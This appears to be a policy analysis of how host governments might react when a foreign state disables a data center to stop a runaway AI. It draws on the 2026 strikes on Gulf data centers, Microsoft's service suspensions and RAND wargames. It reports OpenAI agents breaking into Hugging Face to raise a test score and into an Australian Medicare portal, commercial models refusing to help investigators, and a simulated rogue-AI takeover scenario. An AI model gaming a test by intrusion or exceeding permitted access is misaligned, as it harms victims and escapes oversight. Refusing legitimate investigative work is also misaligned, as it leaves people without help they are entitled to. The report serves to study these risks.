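Iran's Fars News Agency said Iran deliberately targeted the Bahrain site to find out how much such centers helped the enemy's military and intelligence services. Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, notes that the American military runs Anthropic's AI model Claude on Amazon's cloud and uses it for some intelligence work. It is not publicly known whether the strikes interrupted any of this work. Amazon did not answer when DefenseScoop asked whether the three sites held American military workloads. Sean Gorman, an Air Force contractor, told DefenseScoop that Amazon keeps classified and sensitive government work in the United States, but that the Gulf sites could have held contractors' data.

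If Iran bombed the data centers to identify their role, it presumably did not know that role beforehand. RUSI considers it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the American or Israeli military used them. RUSI suggests that Iran also wanted to scare investors away from the Gulf and make ordinary people feel the effects of the war, and that it could have had several of these aims at once.

On March 11 a strike hit a data center in Tehran linked to Bank Sepah, which held salary data for Iran's army and its Revolutionary Guards. CSIS reports that the strike disrupted their pay but does not name the attacker. The same day, a news outlet affiliated with the Guards published a list of 29 "tech targets" in Bahrain, Israel, Qatar and the UAE, all of them facilities of American companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and IBM.

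Three weeks later the Guards gave a different reason. They threatened to hit one company's facility "for every assassination in Iran", and accused American technology companies of helping to find the victims. bne IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations* lists the 18 companies they named, including the Emirati AI company G42. In early April the Guards claimed to have "attacked and destroyed" an Amazon data center in Bahrain in response to assassinations, according to Ynet News' *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain, threatens more attacks*.

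That month Iran's armed forces also released a video threatening Stargate UAE, a $30 billion AI data center under construction near Abu Dhabi. The video showed a map of the supposed location with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* notes that Iran did not carry out the threat.

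The stated reason changed again in July, when the Guards said they had destroyed Amazon's central site in Bahrain with cruise missiles in retaliation for an American strike on the unfinished Darkhovin nuclear power plant. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) found no independent confirmation, and Amazon's Bahrain region had already been offline for months. NDTV reported that within days the Guards claimed to have destroyed an Amazon "intelligence data centre" in Bahrain. Amazon has three sites there, so the Guards may have meant different buildings, but nobody could verify which they had hit.

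Iran could make unverifiable claims and add new reasons without undermining its aim, which was to intimidate. An acting state in an AI emergency needs the host to believe one specific account of what it disabled and why. If it added a second grievance on the third day, perhaps about chip smuggling or a trade dispute, the host would reasonably conclude that the first had been a pretext.

### How the governments and Amazon responded

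The UAE's foreign ministry called the Iranian attacks a violation of its sovereignty and territorial integrity. It said the UAE was acting in self-defense and did not seek escalation, but reserved the right to respond, according to Gulf Daily News. By then Iran had launched more than 1,400 missiles and drones at the UAE. A senior Emirati official told Euronews (2026), "We want to contain the war."

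On behalf of the Gulf states and Jordan, Bahrain wrote a UN Security Council resolution, adopted on March 11, that condemned Iran's strikes on all of them and deplored the targeting of civilian objects (Security Council Report's *S/RES/2817* (2026)). Thirteen members voted for it, and China and Russia abstained (United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026)). After the attack in early April, Bahrain's interior ministry blamed "Iranian aggression" for a fire at a company's site, without naming Amazon (Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain*).

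Amazon was just as reserved about Iran. In its statement, it attributed the disruption in Bahrain to "the ongoing conflict" and said it was working with local authorities. It had staff in the area and customers to keep, and it had nothing to gain by accusing a government that was threatening to attack it again.

The US government spoke mainly about defense. After Iran threatened the 18 companies, the White House said the American military was prepared to curtail any Iranian attacks (Polskie Radio's *White House says U.S. military ready to counter Iran* (2026)). Because the United States was already bombing Iran, its later strikes don't show how it would have responded to the loss of three Amazon buildings in peacetime.

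The war also limits what can be inferred from the hosts' restraint. Two direct hits on data centers were a tiny part of an attack by more than 1,400 weapons, and the Emirati statement responded to the whole attack. The UAE also knew who was attacking and that a war had begun, which are the first things a host would get wrong in an emergency shutdown.

The clearest policy change was in construction. The UAE had planned a single 26-square-kilometer, five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, with Stargate UAE as the first phase. In September 2026, sources told Reuters that the rest would probably become a network of sites across the country, according to The Straits Times. Officials were considering putting some sites underground and housing the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. The redesign includes missile interceptors and electronic jamming. G42, which leads the project,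 said work was going as planned and the details were under continuous review.

These changes would affect an emergency shutdown in opposite ways. If military data moves into the mountains, the UAE could be more confident that the loss of an ordinary site was not an attack on its armed forces. But a system spread across several sites is harder to stop with one narrow action, and any state that sent drones or missiles against a protected site would first have to fight the host's military to get past the air defenses.

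### Three governments and one building

Iran said it was attacking the United States, while Bahrain and the UAE said Iran was attacking them. Both accounts were correct. When a data center is in one country, belongs to a company from a second, and runs programs for users from a third, all three governments can consider themselves attacked and expect advance notice.

Suppose a Japanese company's AI system gets out of control on machines that an American company operates in Abu Dhabi, and a fourth state wants to stop it.

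| Government | Why it might think itself attacked | Why it would expect to be asked first |
|---|---|---|
| The UAE, as host | The damage is on its territory, and its ministries may use the site | It can cut the power and send people into the building |
| The United States, home of the owner | An American company loses property, and its staff may be in danger | It can order the operator to stop the right machines |
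| Japan, home of the workload | A Japanese company loses its data and perhaps its business | The developers know the system best and may be able to stop it themselves |

Each has a reasonable claim to be called first. Calling Washington first might bring the fastest and most precise help, because the American operator can find the machines. But the UAE would then learn that two foreign governments had discussed switching off a building near its capital before telling it. If the acting state called Abu Dhabi first, the UAE could consent to action on its own territory, but might have to ask the operator which machines to stop. Calling all three at once would avoid insulting the UAE but make a leak more likely.

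The acting state may not know whom to call, because outsiders rarely know whose workloads a site holds. RUSI points out that most governments don't know in detail which of their own critical services depend on which cloud sites. Japan might not learn that it had a stake in the building until its company complained.

Involving more governments also raises the chance of a misreading. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of the three had a 20% chance of mistaking the shutdown for an attack. If they decided independently, the chance that at least one would make this mistake is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. In practice they would talk to each other, so a well-informed government could calm the others, or an alarmed one could frighten them. Two of the three are also military allies, so a mistake by one might spread to the other.

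Harding's proposal for Washington would increase the risk to a state that disables an American-owned data center. She wants Washington to declare that an attack on critical American companies' assets counts as an attack on the United States, without specifying which companies. "The first test of such a policy should be met with decisive force", she writes. The policy is meant for enemies such as Iran, but the first test might come from a state that disabled a data center in the Gulf because of a real emergency. The host might accept that state's explanation but would have no say in the American response.

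Disabling a data center could also draw in a second host state, because customers usually recover from an outage by moving their workloads elsewhere. After the March strikes, Amazon advised customers in the Gulf to move their workloads to other regions, which was sensible advice for a customer such as a bank. But a customer whose AI system was the reason for the shutdown could follow the same advice in good faith and restart the system from a backup in another country. The acting state would then face a second host that had no connection with the first dispute. To prevent this, someone would have to tell the operator quickly which customer's workload to hold back, which is hard to do without involving the operator's home government.

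Some states have already agreed on terms for keeping computers on each other's territory. In 2017 Estonia arranged to keep backups of its tax and land records in a "data embassy" in Luxembourg. Luxembourg hosts the machines, but Estonia keeps exclusive jurisdiction over the data, as EnterpriseAM explains. Under such an arrangement, both governments at least know in advance that an outage there concerns Estonia too, whereas ordinary cloud contracts don't give the host state this kind of notice.

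### Microsoft's disputes in India and The Hague

The operator or another supplier could stop a system by withdrawing its service, without using drones. Two disputes over Microsoft's services in 2025 show, on a small scale, how customers and governments react to such withdrawals.

Rosneft, the Russian state oil company, owns 49% of Nayara Energy, which runs one of India's largest oil refineries. The European Union put sanctions on Nayara on July 18, 2025, and four days later Microsoft suspended Nayara's email and chat services. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, arguing that it had paid for its licenses and that neither Indian nor American law required the suspension. Microsoft restored the services on July 30 and said it was talking with the EU about continuing them. The court closed the case without deciding whether Microsoft had been entitled to suspend them.

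Here, too, several governments had a stake. EU officials had written the rule, an American company had applied it, and an Indian company lost access to its email because of a Russian shareholder. India's foreign ministry had already said that India does not subscribe to unilateral sanctions, but it had no obvious government to blame for Microsoft's decision. Indian commentators called for more homegrown software. In October the home minister, Amit Shah, announced that he had moved his email to the Indian provider Zoho. He did so during a campaign for Indian products prompted in good part by new American tariffs, so the Nayara dispute can explain only part of his decision.

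The facts are less clear in the dispute over the email of Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. The Associated Press reported that he had switched to a Swiss provider after losing his Microsoft account. Microsoft denied suspending services to the court, but a spokesperson referred to "the disconnection of its sanctioned official". Both accounts can be true if only Khan lost access. It is unclear from them whether Microsoft or the court disconnected him, and under how much American pressure.

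European governments cited the episode as a reason to depend less on American software, but they did not treat it as an attack. In October the court confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office programs with openDesk, a package from a company owned by the German government. Microsoft had promised that spring to challenge in court any order to stop its cloud services in Europe. The promise was meant to reassure customers, but it also implies that Microsoft's lawyers might resist an order issued in a real emergency.

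Lawsuits and new software are much milder than what a host might do after an air strike, but the harm in these cases was also limited. One refinery lost its office software for eight days, and one official lost an email account. Neither India nor the Netherlands lost hospitals or military systems. The cases are better evidence that customers gradually leave a supplier after seeing it cut someone off, as Beijing started to leave Nvidia in the dispute over the H20 chip. If a state uses its companies to stop one dangerous system, the next one may run on machines those companies cannot reach.

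### Who could switch off American chips in the Gulf

The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centers in the United States to get Nvidia's chips and other advanced American technology, according to The Straits Times. Stargate UAE is planned to have one gigawatt of capacity, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. Larry Ellison of Oracle, one of the partners, says the finished site could connect every Emirati government agency to the most advanced AI models. If it does, a shutdown could affect the whole government.

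Several parties could stop such a site or parts of it, with very different degrees of control.

| Who | What they could do | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| The company operating the machines | Close accounts or shut down servers through its own software | Local staff and the host's government could intervene |
| The AI developer | Withdraw its model or its customers' access | Copies already on the site might keep running |
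| Nvidia | Stop providing updates, repairs and new chips | It denies having a remote off switch, and installed chips would keep working for some time |
| The US government | Order American companies to do any of these, or refuse new export licenses | It needs the companies' cooperation, and a revoked license does not stop a running chip |
| The UAE | Cut the power or enter the building | It may not know which machines to stop |

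The American government's quickest way to shut down AI in a Gulf data center is to order the operator or the developer to do it. The June 2026 order that led Anthropic to turn off Fable 5 everywhere shows that Washington is willing to give such orders, and that a company may not be able to limit the shutdown to its intended targets. Help Net Security, reporting on a model of AI as national power, relays a comparison with air forces, in which a country that buys aircraft it cannot build depends on a supplier that can cut it off. The UAE is already familiar with this risk from its aircraft, but relying on foreign AI to run its ministries extends the risk to civilian government.

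Washington has not published the full terms of its chip licenses for the Gulf. The known terms concern investment, China and security, and none covers an AI system that gets out of control. Adding a term that lets the operator stop a cluster under stated conditions could help. If the UAE had agreed to it, Emirati officials would know the procedure when the machines shut down, could check whether the operator had followed it, and would have someone to call. A rival such as Iran could not easily imitate a command sent through the agreed channel with the right codes, so the UAE could rule out some kinds of sabotage within minutes.

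The contract term would have to be specific. Microsoft had contracts with Nayara, and the two companies still disagreed about whether a third party's sanctions allowed Microsoft to stop service. A clause that let an American company suspend service whenever American law or "security" required it would do little to build the UAE's trust, because Washington could use it in a dispute over oil or Emirati ties with China. The UAE would be more likely to accept a clause that applied only to loss of control, gave its own engineers the evidence, set a time limit after which both governments must agree to keep the machines off, and compensated it for damage if the alarm was false. The UAE would also want to keep essential government services on other machines.

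Even with a good clause, the UAE would wonder whether Washington was acting in good faith. The clause would also cover only the states that signed it. China has no company inside Stargate UAE that it could order to stop a server, and it is unlikely to get one under the American deal. If Beijing came to believe that an AI system there was out of control, it could ask Washington or Abu Dhabi for help, hack the site or attack it. The clause would make an American shutdown easier for the UAE to accept, but it would not give China a milder way to act alone.

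## The AI agent intrusions of 2026, and older incidents blamed on the wrong state

The UAE and Bahrain knew who had attacked the data centers on their soil, but two victims of AI intrusions in the summer of 2026 did not at first know who was responsible. AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and into an Australian government website. In both cases the agents belonged to OpenAI, the American maker of ChatGPT, which had not intended the intrusions. Hugging Face called the police before it knew whose agents they were. OpenAI told Australia about the intrusion there almost three months after it happened.

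The agents did not shut anything down, so these incidents are weak evidence of how a host state would react to an outage. They are better evidence of how a victim finds out who was responsible for an intrusion that nobody ordered.

### Hugging Face calls the police

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16. The company had detected the intrusion earlier that week, after the intruder had spent a weekend moving through its internal systems. It could tell that AI agents had carried out the intrusion, but not which model ran them. It thought the model might be a commercial one with its safeguards disabled or one that anyone can download. Either way, it assumed there was an attacker, and it reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

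Five days later OpenAI announced that the models were its own. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) explains that the models had been taking a cybersecurity test, inferred that Hugging Face might hold material related to the test, and broke in to get a higher score. Investigators often start by asking who would gain from a break-in, and that question would not have led them to a model cheating on a test.

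Hugging Face had good records of its own, and its engineers used AI to go through more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstruct the intrusion in hours instead of days. They learned which systems and passwords the intruder had touched, but not who had sent it. The commercial AI models they tried first had refused to help because the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so they ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, on their own machines. A government investigating a disabled data center might run into the same refusals, and would probably not want to use a rival's model to determine whether that country was responsible.

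The uncertainty could also have affected policy. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), published the day before OpenAI came forward, mentioned that the Trump administration was considering a ban on open-source models. If OpenAI had not come forward, supporters of a ban could have cited the break-in, even though the models responsible came from a leading American company. Booth notes that OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose its role. New laws in California and New York require companies to report an incident only if it risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

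### An email to a public inbox

The Australian case is better documented. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November. An agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, does not appear to have noticed.

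| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened | Who now knew |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent enters the portal | Apparently nobody |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team records the intrusion | OpenAI |
| September 10, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails an inbox for tips from the public | Still nobody in the Australian government |
| September 11, 2:12 p.m. | Staff find the email during a daily check | Services Australia's security team |
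| September 15 | Testers confirm that the portal had a security flaw | Services Australia |
| September 19 | The news reaches the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials | The center of government |
| September 24 | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the intrusion | The public |

OpenAI was responsible for 83 of the 97 days between the intrusion and the announcement. It took 54 days to notice what its agent had done and another 29 to tell anyone in Australia. Its email then took nine days to get from a public inbox to the prime minister's office. If a state disabled a data center and sent its explanation to the wrong inbox, the host's leaders could spend nine days preparing to retaliate before they saw it.

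OpenAI apologized on September 29. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that the company had waited because it wanted to give the government a full account, and that it now thought it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. An acting state would also be tempted to wait until its account was complete, but the host state would have much less patience because its ministries would be offline in the meantime.

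### What the ministers said

Albanese announced the intrusion while he was in New York for the UN General Assembly. In the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), he said that the agent had reached public and non-public files, but that he did not believe it had reached personal information. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, was helping to find out which other systems were affected. Albanese called the breach "obviously unacceptable" and, according to Hall's *OpenAI's agent hacking Australia is a warning for governments everywhere*, said there would be "legal consequences". TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026) reports that he also complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the delay and the use of a public mailbox.

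The government was unsure how far the problem extended. After reports that the agent had breached four sites, the acting prime minister, Richard Marles, said there had been only normal access to public information at three of them. Five days later, OpenAI counted two of those three among the breaches in its apology, according to Smalley and Greig. The government and OpenAI gave different accounts even though they were cooperating and nothing had stopped working.

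The prime minister's department (PM&C) then reviewed the government's response. Its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* criticized OpenAI for when and how it disclosed the incident, but also found fault with the government. The government's procedures for malicious cyberattacks were good and well tested, but they were not designed to recognize an incident like this one. Officials were unsure whether it was new, so they did not consider its wider implications early on. A host that lost a data center would presumably also use its procedures for malicious attacks, which would lead its officials to look for an enemy.

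### Whether the logs settled it

OpenAI's records established who was responsible in both cases, but only because OpenAI searched them and came forward. After the Hugging Face incident, it began checking billions of test and training runs, and in doing so found the Australian intrusion. PM&C observes that developers can best see what their models do. A victim therefore depends on the developer for much of the evidence, including any that implicates the developer.

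Outsiders could verify less. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, reported the day after the announcement that neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's logs. Some security researchers doubted that the agent had needed to hack anything. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said it was still unclear whether this was a hack in the normal sense. The documents tabled in November weaken these doubts because they show that Services Australia's own testers had confirmed a flaw, but they do not replace the logs.

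Researchers can sometimes identify an agent without its developer's help. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, used public records of web activity to link attempted intrusions at several sites, including an Australian health institute, to groups of agents that others had already traced to OpenAI. OpenAI acknowledged that much of it overlapped with cases it was investigating. Transluce could make the link because the agents had left traces on a public service, and a more careful intruder would leave fewer.

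### If OpenAI had been silent, or Chinese

If OpenAI had said nothing, Australia might never have learned of the intrusion, and the case Hugging Face reported to police might have remained unsolved. Smalley and Greig note that Anthropic has also admitted its agents compromised at least three organizations, which it has not named. The public cannot tell whether any of those victims first blamed someone else.

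If Australian staff had instead noticed the agent themselves as it took files from a government health portal in June, they would probably have suspected a foreign intelligence service. In 2024 the Australian Signals Directorate led eight countries' agencies in accusing hackers working for China's Ministry of State Security of breaking into Australian networks. An accidental intrusion would have fitted this pattern well and might have been recorded as another Chinese operation.

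If the agent had belonged to a Chinese company that sent the same email, Australian officials would have wondered whether an intelligence service had written the email to explain away an operation they were about to discover. They could have asked for the agent's logs and compared them with their own. A match would have proved that the agent entered the portal, but not that it acted without orders. To check for orders, officials would have needed the agent's instructions, which a guilty developer could have rewritten. The company might also have taken longer to send the email, since Chinese rules limit what companies may tell foreigners about undisclosed security flaws.

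Each real accident also makes a false excuse more believable. A state whose hackers are caught in a foreign network can now say that an experimental agent got in by accident, and the victim will know that this does happen.

### How far Australia's reaction generalizes

Australia responded with inquiries and complaints. A parliamentary inquiry called the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic to appear, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe* (2026). Pearlman's *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Altman did not attend the hearing in Sydney on October 6. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, went instead and apologized. In November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, which include considering a duty to report AI incidents within a fixed time.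 It is also weighing a new offense of "failure to prevent" such incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026).

One recommendation is to keep encouraging leading AI companies to do research and training in Australia, to give the government more leverage over them. Few governments would invite a rival's companies to do more work in their country after a break-in. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Hall that "Australia wants OpenAI to be there", so Australia and OpenAI should be able to settle the matter.

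The Australian case suggests only that a government is likely to stay calm when a company from an allied country harms it slightly and by accident. In an emergency shutdown, a foreign state would deliberately do far more damage. The 2022 cyberattack that led Albania to break with Iran is closer to that situation. The Albanian and Australian cases differ in the harm, the intent and the relationship between the countries, so comparing them cannot show which of these most affected the governments' responses.

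A host state would probably share the complaint about how OpenAI gave notice. An ally that had lost nothing was angry about a late email to a public inbox, and a host whose hospitals were offline would be angrier.

### Three older false leads

In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq over weapons inspections, someone broke into unclassified American military computers, some of which helped manage troop deployments. Part of the traffic came through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates, one of the few routes into Iraq at the time. Senior officials feared Iraq was trying to disrupt the buildup, and the deputy defense secretary, John Hamre, warned President Bill Clinton that this might be the start of a cyberwar. Investigators called the case Solar Sunrise. They traced the intruders through a provider in northern California and searched the homes of two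 high school students on February 25, about three weeks after the military had noticed the break-ins. An 18-year-old Israeli, Ehud Tenenbaum, had been coaching them.

Suspecting Iraq was reasonable on the evidence available, because the timing, targets and route all fitted, but all three were misleading. Two days before the searches, the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, reached an unrelated agreement on inspections in Baghdad, so Clinton did not bomb Iraq that month. Without that agreement, the United States might have started bombing Iraq before anyone knew that the hackers were teenagers.

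In the Olympic case, somebody planted the false lead deliberately. On February 9, 2018, during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, malicious software disabled the Wi-Fi, the official website and other systems. Parts of the code resembled the work of North Korean hackers, whose government had sent Kim Jong Un's sister to the ceremony. The organizers confirmed an attack within two days but declined to name a culprit. Two weeks later, American officials anonymously told The Washington Post that Russian military spies had carried out the attack and tried to make it look like North Korea's work. In March, the security company Kaspersky showed that an apparently North Korean fingerprint in the code was forged. The United States charged six Russian officers in October 2020, 32 months after the attack.

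South Korea was then trying to improve relations with the North, which gave it a political reason not to jump to conclusions. A government already looking for a reason to punish North Korea might have believed the forgery.

The Iberian blackout of April 2025 had no attacker. That day, the president of Andalusia, Juanma Moreno, suggested that only a cyberattack could explain an outage of that size. People also spread a false quotation online in which European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen blamed Russia. The Spanish government's report, published seven weeks later, found no sign of a cyberattack. Grid voltage had risen too high, power plants had disconnected to prevent damage, and each disconnection had raised the voltage further.

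| Incident | Early suspicion | Cause | What corrected it | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Sunrise, 1998 | Iraq | Two Californian students and an Israeli teenager | Tracing through an internet provider | About three weeks |
| Winter Olympics, 2018 | North Korea | Russian military intelligence | Proof that part of the code was forged | Four weeks, and 32 months to criminal charges |
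| Iberian blackout, 2025 | A cyberattack | Excessive voltage | Measurements from the grid and power plants | Seven weeks, and almost 11 months to the final European account |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | An unknown attacker | OpenAI's models | OpenAI's announcement | Five days after Hugging Face went public |
| Australia, 2026 | None | OpenAI's agent | OpenAI's email | 83 days after the intrusion |

Even the shortest of these times is longer than a cabinet would want to wait if it feared a first strike.

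### An accident blamed on a rival

A host could blame a rival for an outage that nobody intended, such as one caused by a cooling failure or by an AI agent that breaks something while doing an ordinary task. To correct this mistake, the host needs to know how the outage began. Evidence of a cooling failure is in the building's sensors and maintenance records, which the host can usually get without asking a foreign government. Ruling out an intruder takes longer, because finding no trace of one doesn't prove there was none.

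If an AI agent caused the outage, the best evidence may be in another country, with the agent's developer. The host could ask the few companies that run large numbers of agents whether any of theirs were in these machines at nine on Friday evening. A company that knew where and when to look could presumably answer much faster than OpenAI did when it searched billions of runs for any kind of misbehavior. If the company were in a rival state, an incident channel between the two governments would make it easier to ask.

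The company's answer would be most useful during a military crisis, when the host is quickest to suspect its opponent, as Washington suspected Baghdad in 1998. It would also be harder to get then, because a rival government might forbid the company to reply. Attribution was also difficult in RAND's exercises on a cyberattack by uncontrolled AI.

### A real shutdown blamed on the wrong state

The host could also correctly conclude that a foreign government disabled its data center but blame the wrong government. For example, a European government might stop a runaway AI system in China without announcing it, and Beijing might blame Washington. The building's sensors can show that the failure was deliberate but not who caused it. Forensic work may eventually identify the culprit, but in the Olympic case it took weeks to expose one forgery and years to produce charges.

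The United States could do little to clear itself. Beijing would expect a denial whether or not the United States was responsible, and no country can open all its secret operations to inspection to prove that it did nothing. American intelligence might learn who was responsible, but sharing the proof would expose an ally.

If the host blamed the wrong country, the acting state could correct the error within minutes by admitting what it had done. It might be tempted to stay silent, since the host's anger would then fall on the other country. Silence would be extremely dangerous if that country had nuclear weapons and began preparing for an attack it had done nothing to provoke.

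Beijing might also suspect that a small ally was taking the blame for Washington, so the admission would have to include something only the responsible state could know, such as the key to an encrypted statement that Beijing had received before the shutdown. Even this would not rule out help from Washington.

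## RAND's exercises on a cyberattack by uncontrolled AI

In spring 2025 the American research organization RAND gave four groups of officials and analysts two hours to respond to a simulated cyberattack of unknown origin, playing the US president's top security advisers. Halfway through, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried it out. Real victims have needed anywhere from days to years to learn who attacked them. The players wanted to confront China if it was responsible, but to work closely with it if an AI was. A host government whose data center has just failed would have to make a similar choice between confronting the acting state and working with it, with less information than the players had.

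### Twenty-six deaths in Los Angeles

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes RAND's exercises on a scenario called Robot Insurgency. Each group of players acted as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, where cabinet members agree on recommendations to the president. In the first turn, the players learned that a cyberattack had hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the computers that run water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country. Intelligence agencies reported similar attacks around the world, but the players got no information about who was responsible.

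The second turn was set a week later. The players received confirmation that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents had spread worldwide and begun taking over factories, and nobody knew their goals.

Fifty people took part. Seven were current or former senior American officials, ten were current or former government staff, and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, 15 of them junior. The mix varied a great deal between groups. The third had one government participant and 11 analysts, while the last had 11 government participants and no analysts.

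### China as enemy or partner

All four groups discussed who was the most likely culprit, and what the players wanted to do depended on who they thought it was. China is the only country Smith and colleagues name as a suspect, though they do not say how many players suspected it.

| Suspected culprit | What the players thought it called for | China's role |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treating the attack as an act of war and heading off Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
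| Terrorists | A broad international coalition | Desirable member |
| A rogue AI | Locking down networks quickly to stop it from spreading | Essential partner |

The players saw that they could not do all of these at once. It would be very hard to mobilize against China around Taiwan while asking China for help with a rogue AI. A wrong guess in the first hours could undermine the right response a week later, because Beijing would by then be reacting to the mobilization. The report does not give each group's final advice to the president, so it is unclear whether any group would have made this mistake.

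A host could limit its own options in the same way. If it put its forces on alert against the acting state on Friday night, it would find it hard to ask that state on Saturday where else the AI system might be running.

Other American players have disagreed about how long to wait for proof. An account of a different cyberattack exercise, republished by The Republic of Agora (2025), describes players who feared that delay would fail to deter Moscow. One said, "We should be willing to jump the gun." Others doubted that allies would support the use of force without certainty. When the suspect was China, the scenario also included a move against Taiwan and an American mobilization, and players then seemed to question less who was responsible. They treated the military crisis as a substitute for evidence, much as Washington did when it suspected Iraq in 1998.

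### Steps that do not depend on the culprit

The Robot Insurgency players also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible for the attack. They proposed strengthening the cyber defenses of infrastructure and military command, isolating data centers that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralize dangerous robots and vehicles.

Isolating a data center is close to what an acting state would want from a host. The host's cabinet might agree to isolation even if it doesn't believe the acting state's account, because a data center breached by foreign hackers would also need to be isolated. The host's own security officials might already be recommending it.

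Players in all four runs worried about further attacks. They said uncertainty about whether more attacks were coming would push them toward more aggressive responses and toward preventive action, even if that action was itself disruptive. This is a problem for an acting state that has to disable several sites over several days.

The players also wanted to take vulnerable infrastructure offline before the attackers reached it, but they did not know what to unplug. They relied on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical infrastructure sectors, which suggests that officials under pressure use formal designations to decide what to protect first. Data centers have no sector of their own, so officials working through that list could easily reach them late.

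### After the news about the AI

In the second turn, all four groups wanted to attack the AI but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. The AI agents were running all over the world, so some targets would presumably have been in other countries. Smith and colleagues report no discussion of how those countries' governments might react.

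All four groups said they would need international cooperation, including with China. They wanted the United States to set up a back channel to Beijing before any emergency, so that both governments would already be familiar with the danger. They also wanted ways to deter China and other states from taking advantage while the United States was busy. Beijing might therefore receive a request for help and a military warning at about the same time, and its generals would probably pay more attention to the warning.

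Players in one group pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications. They wanted secure channels that did not depend on the compromised networks. Without such channels, a government that received a call for help might not know whether the AI had made the call.

The exercise presents China and a rogue AI as different culprits, but an AI that escaped from a Chinese company would partly fit both descriptions. The players seem to have noticed this problem, because they asked for ways to trace the agents' owner and to tell an accident from a deliberate attack. If a foreign state disabled a data center in an emergency shutdown, the host would also need to know both whether its own company's AI had escaped and whether the foreign state had acted for that reason.

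### Explosions that look like a first strike

In November 2025, a month after the report on the exercises came out, its co-author Michael Vermeer examined the electromagnetic pulse more closely. The pulse could badly damage power grids and telecommunications, which people would need to fight the AI. The AI might survive on shielded machines or in stored backups, so the attack could leave humanity worse off than the AI.

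Vermeer estimates that a strong electromagnetic pulse over a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 nuclear detonations. Unless the United States had communicated with other countries and credibly signaled its intent, the detonations "would look exactly like a preemptive nuclear strike" and would invite nuclear retaliation from adversaries and even partners.

Vermeer notes that the explosions would have to be spaced out, because the atmosphere needs an unknown amount of time to recover after each one. This spacing would make things worse, because a nuclear-armed country could see the first warhead explode and know that more were coming. Its power and telephones would be failing, and it might have only the gap between explosions to decide whether to launch its own weapons. Meanwhile, the acting state would be trying to explain itself while its explosions destroyed the networks it was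 using to communicate.

The other measures in the paper would also do a lot of harm to bystanders. A global internet shutdown would disrupt finance, public safety, traffic control and some military functions. Vermeer also considers programs that would copy themselves from machine to machine, either to use up the computing power the AI needs or to find and delete it. These programs might also get out of control, and a host state that found one in a military network would call it malware, with some justification.

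Vermeer thinks that if the acting state can identify specific targets, options such as cutting the power to a group of data centers would probably do less damage and carry less risk of massive retaliation than a nuclear attack on the electricity grid. Such options could still be very damaging or risky.

### When the players consider sabotage

In Cyber Surprise, another scenario in the RAND series, China uses AI to take the lead in cyber capability. RAND ran it six times, and players took an interest in disrupting the Chinese lead. A Chinese official who read RAND's published reports would learn that the kind of people who might one day call Beijing about an emergency have also considered interfering with Chinese AI for competitive reasons.

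Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe six runs of a third scenario, Two Moonshots, in another report with the main title *Infinite Potential*. In it, China starts a $200 billion program to build AGI within 12 months. A leading American company then claims to have reached AGI and asks the US government for help.

Players who worried more about falling behind wanted to counter China's progress or speed up America's, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. How seriously players considered options that could make a crisis with China less stable depended on how large an advantage they thought the first country to build AGI would gain.

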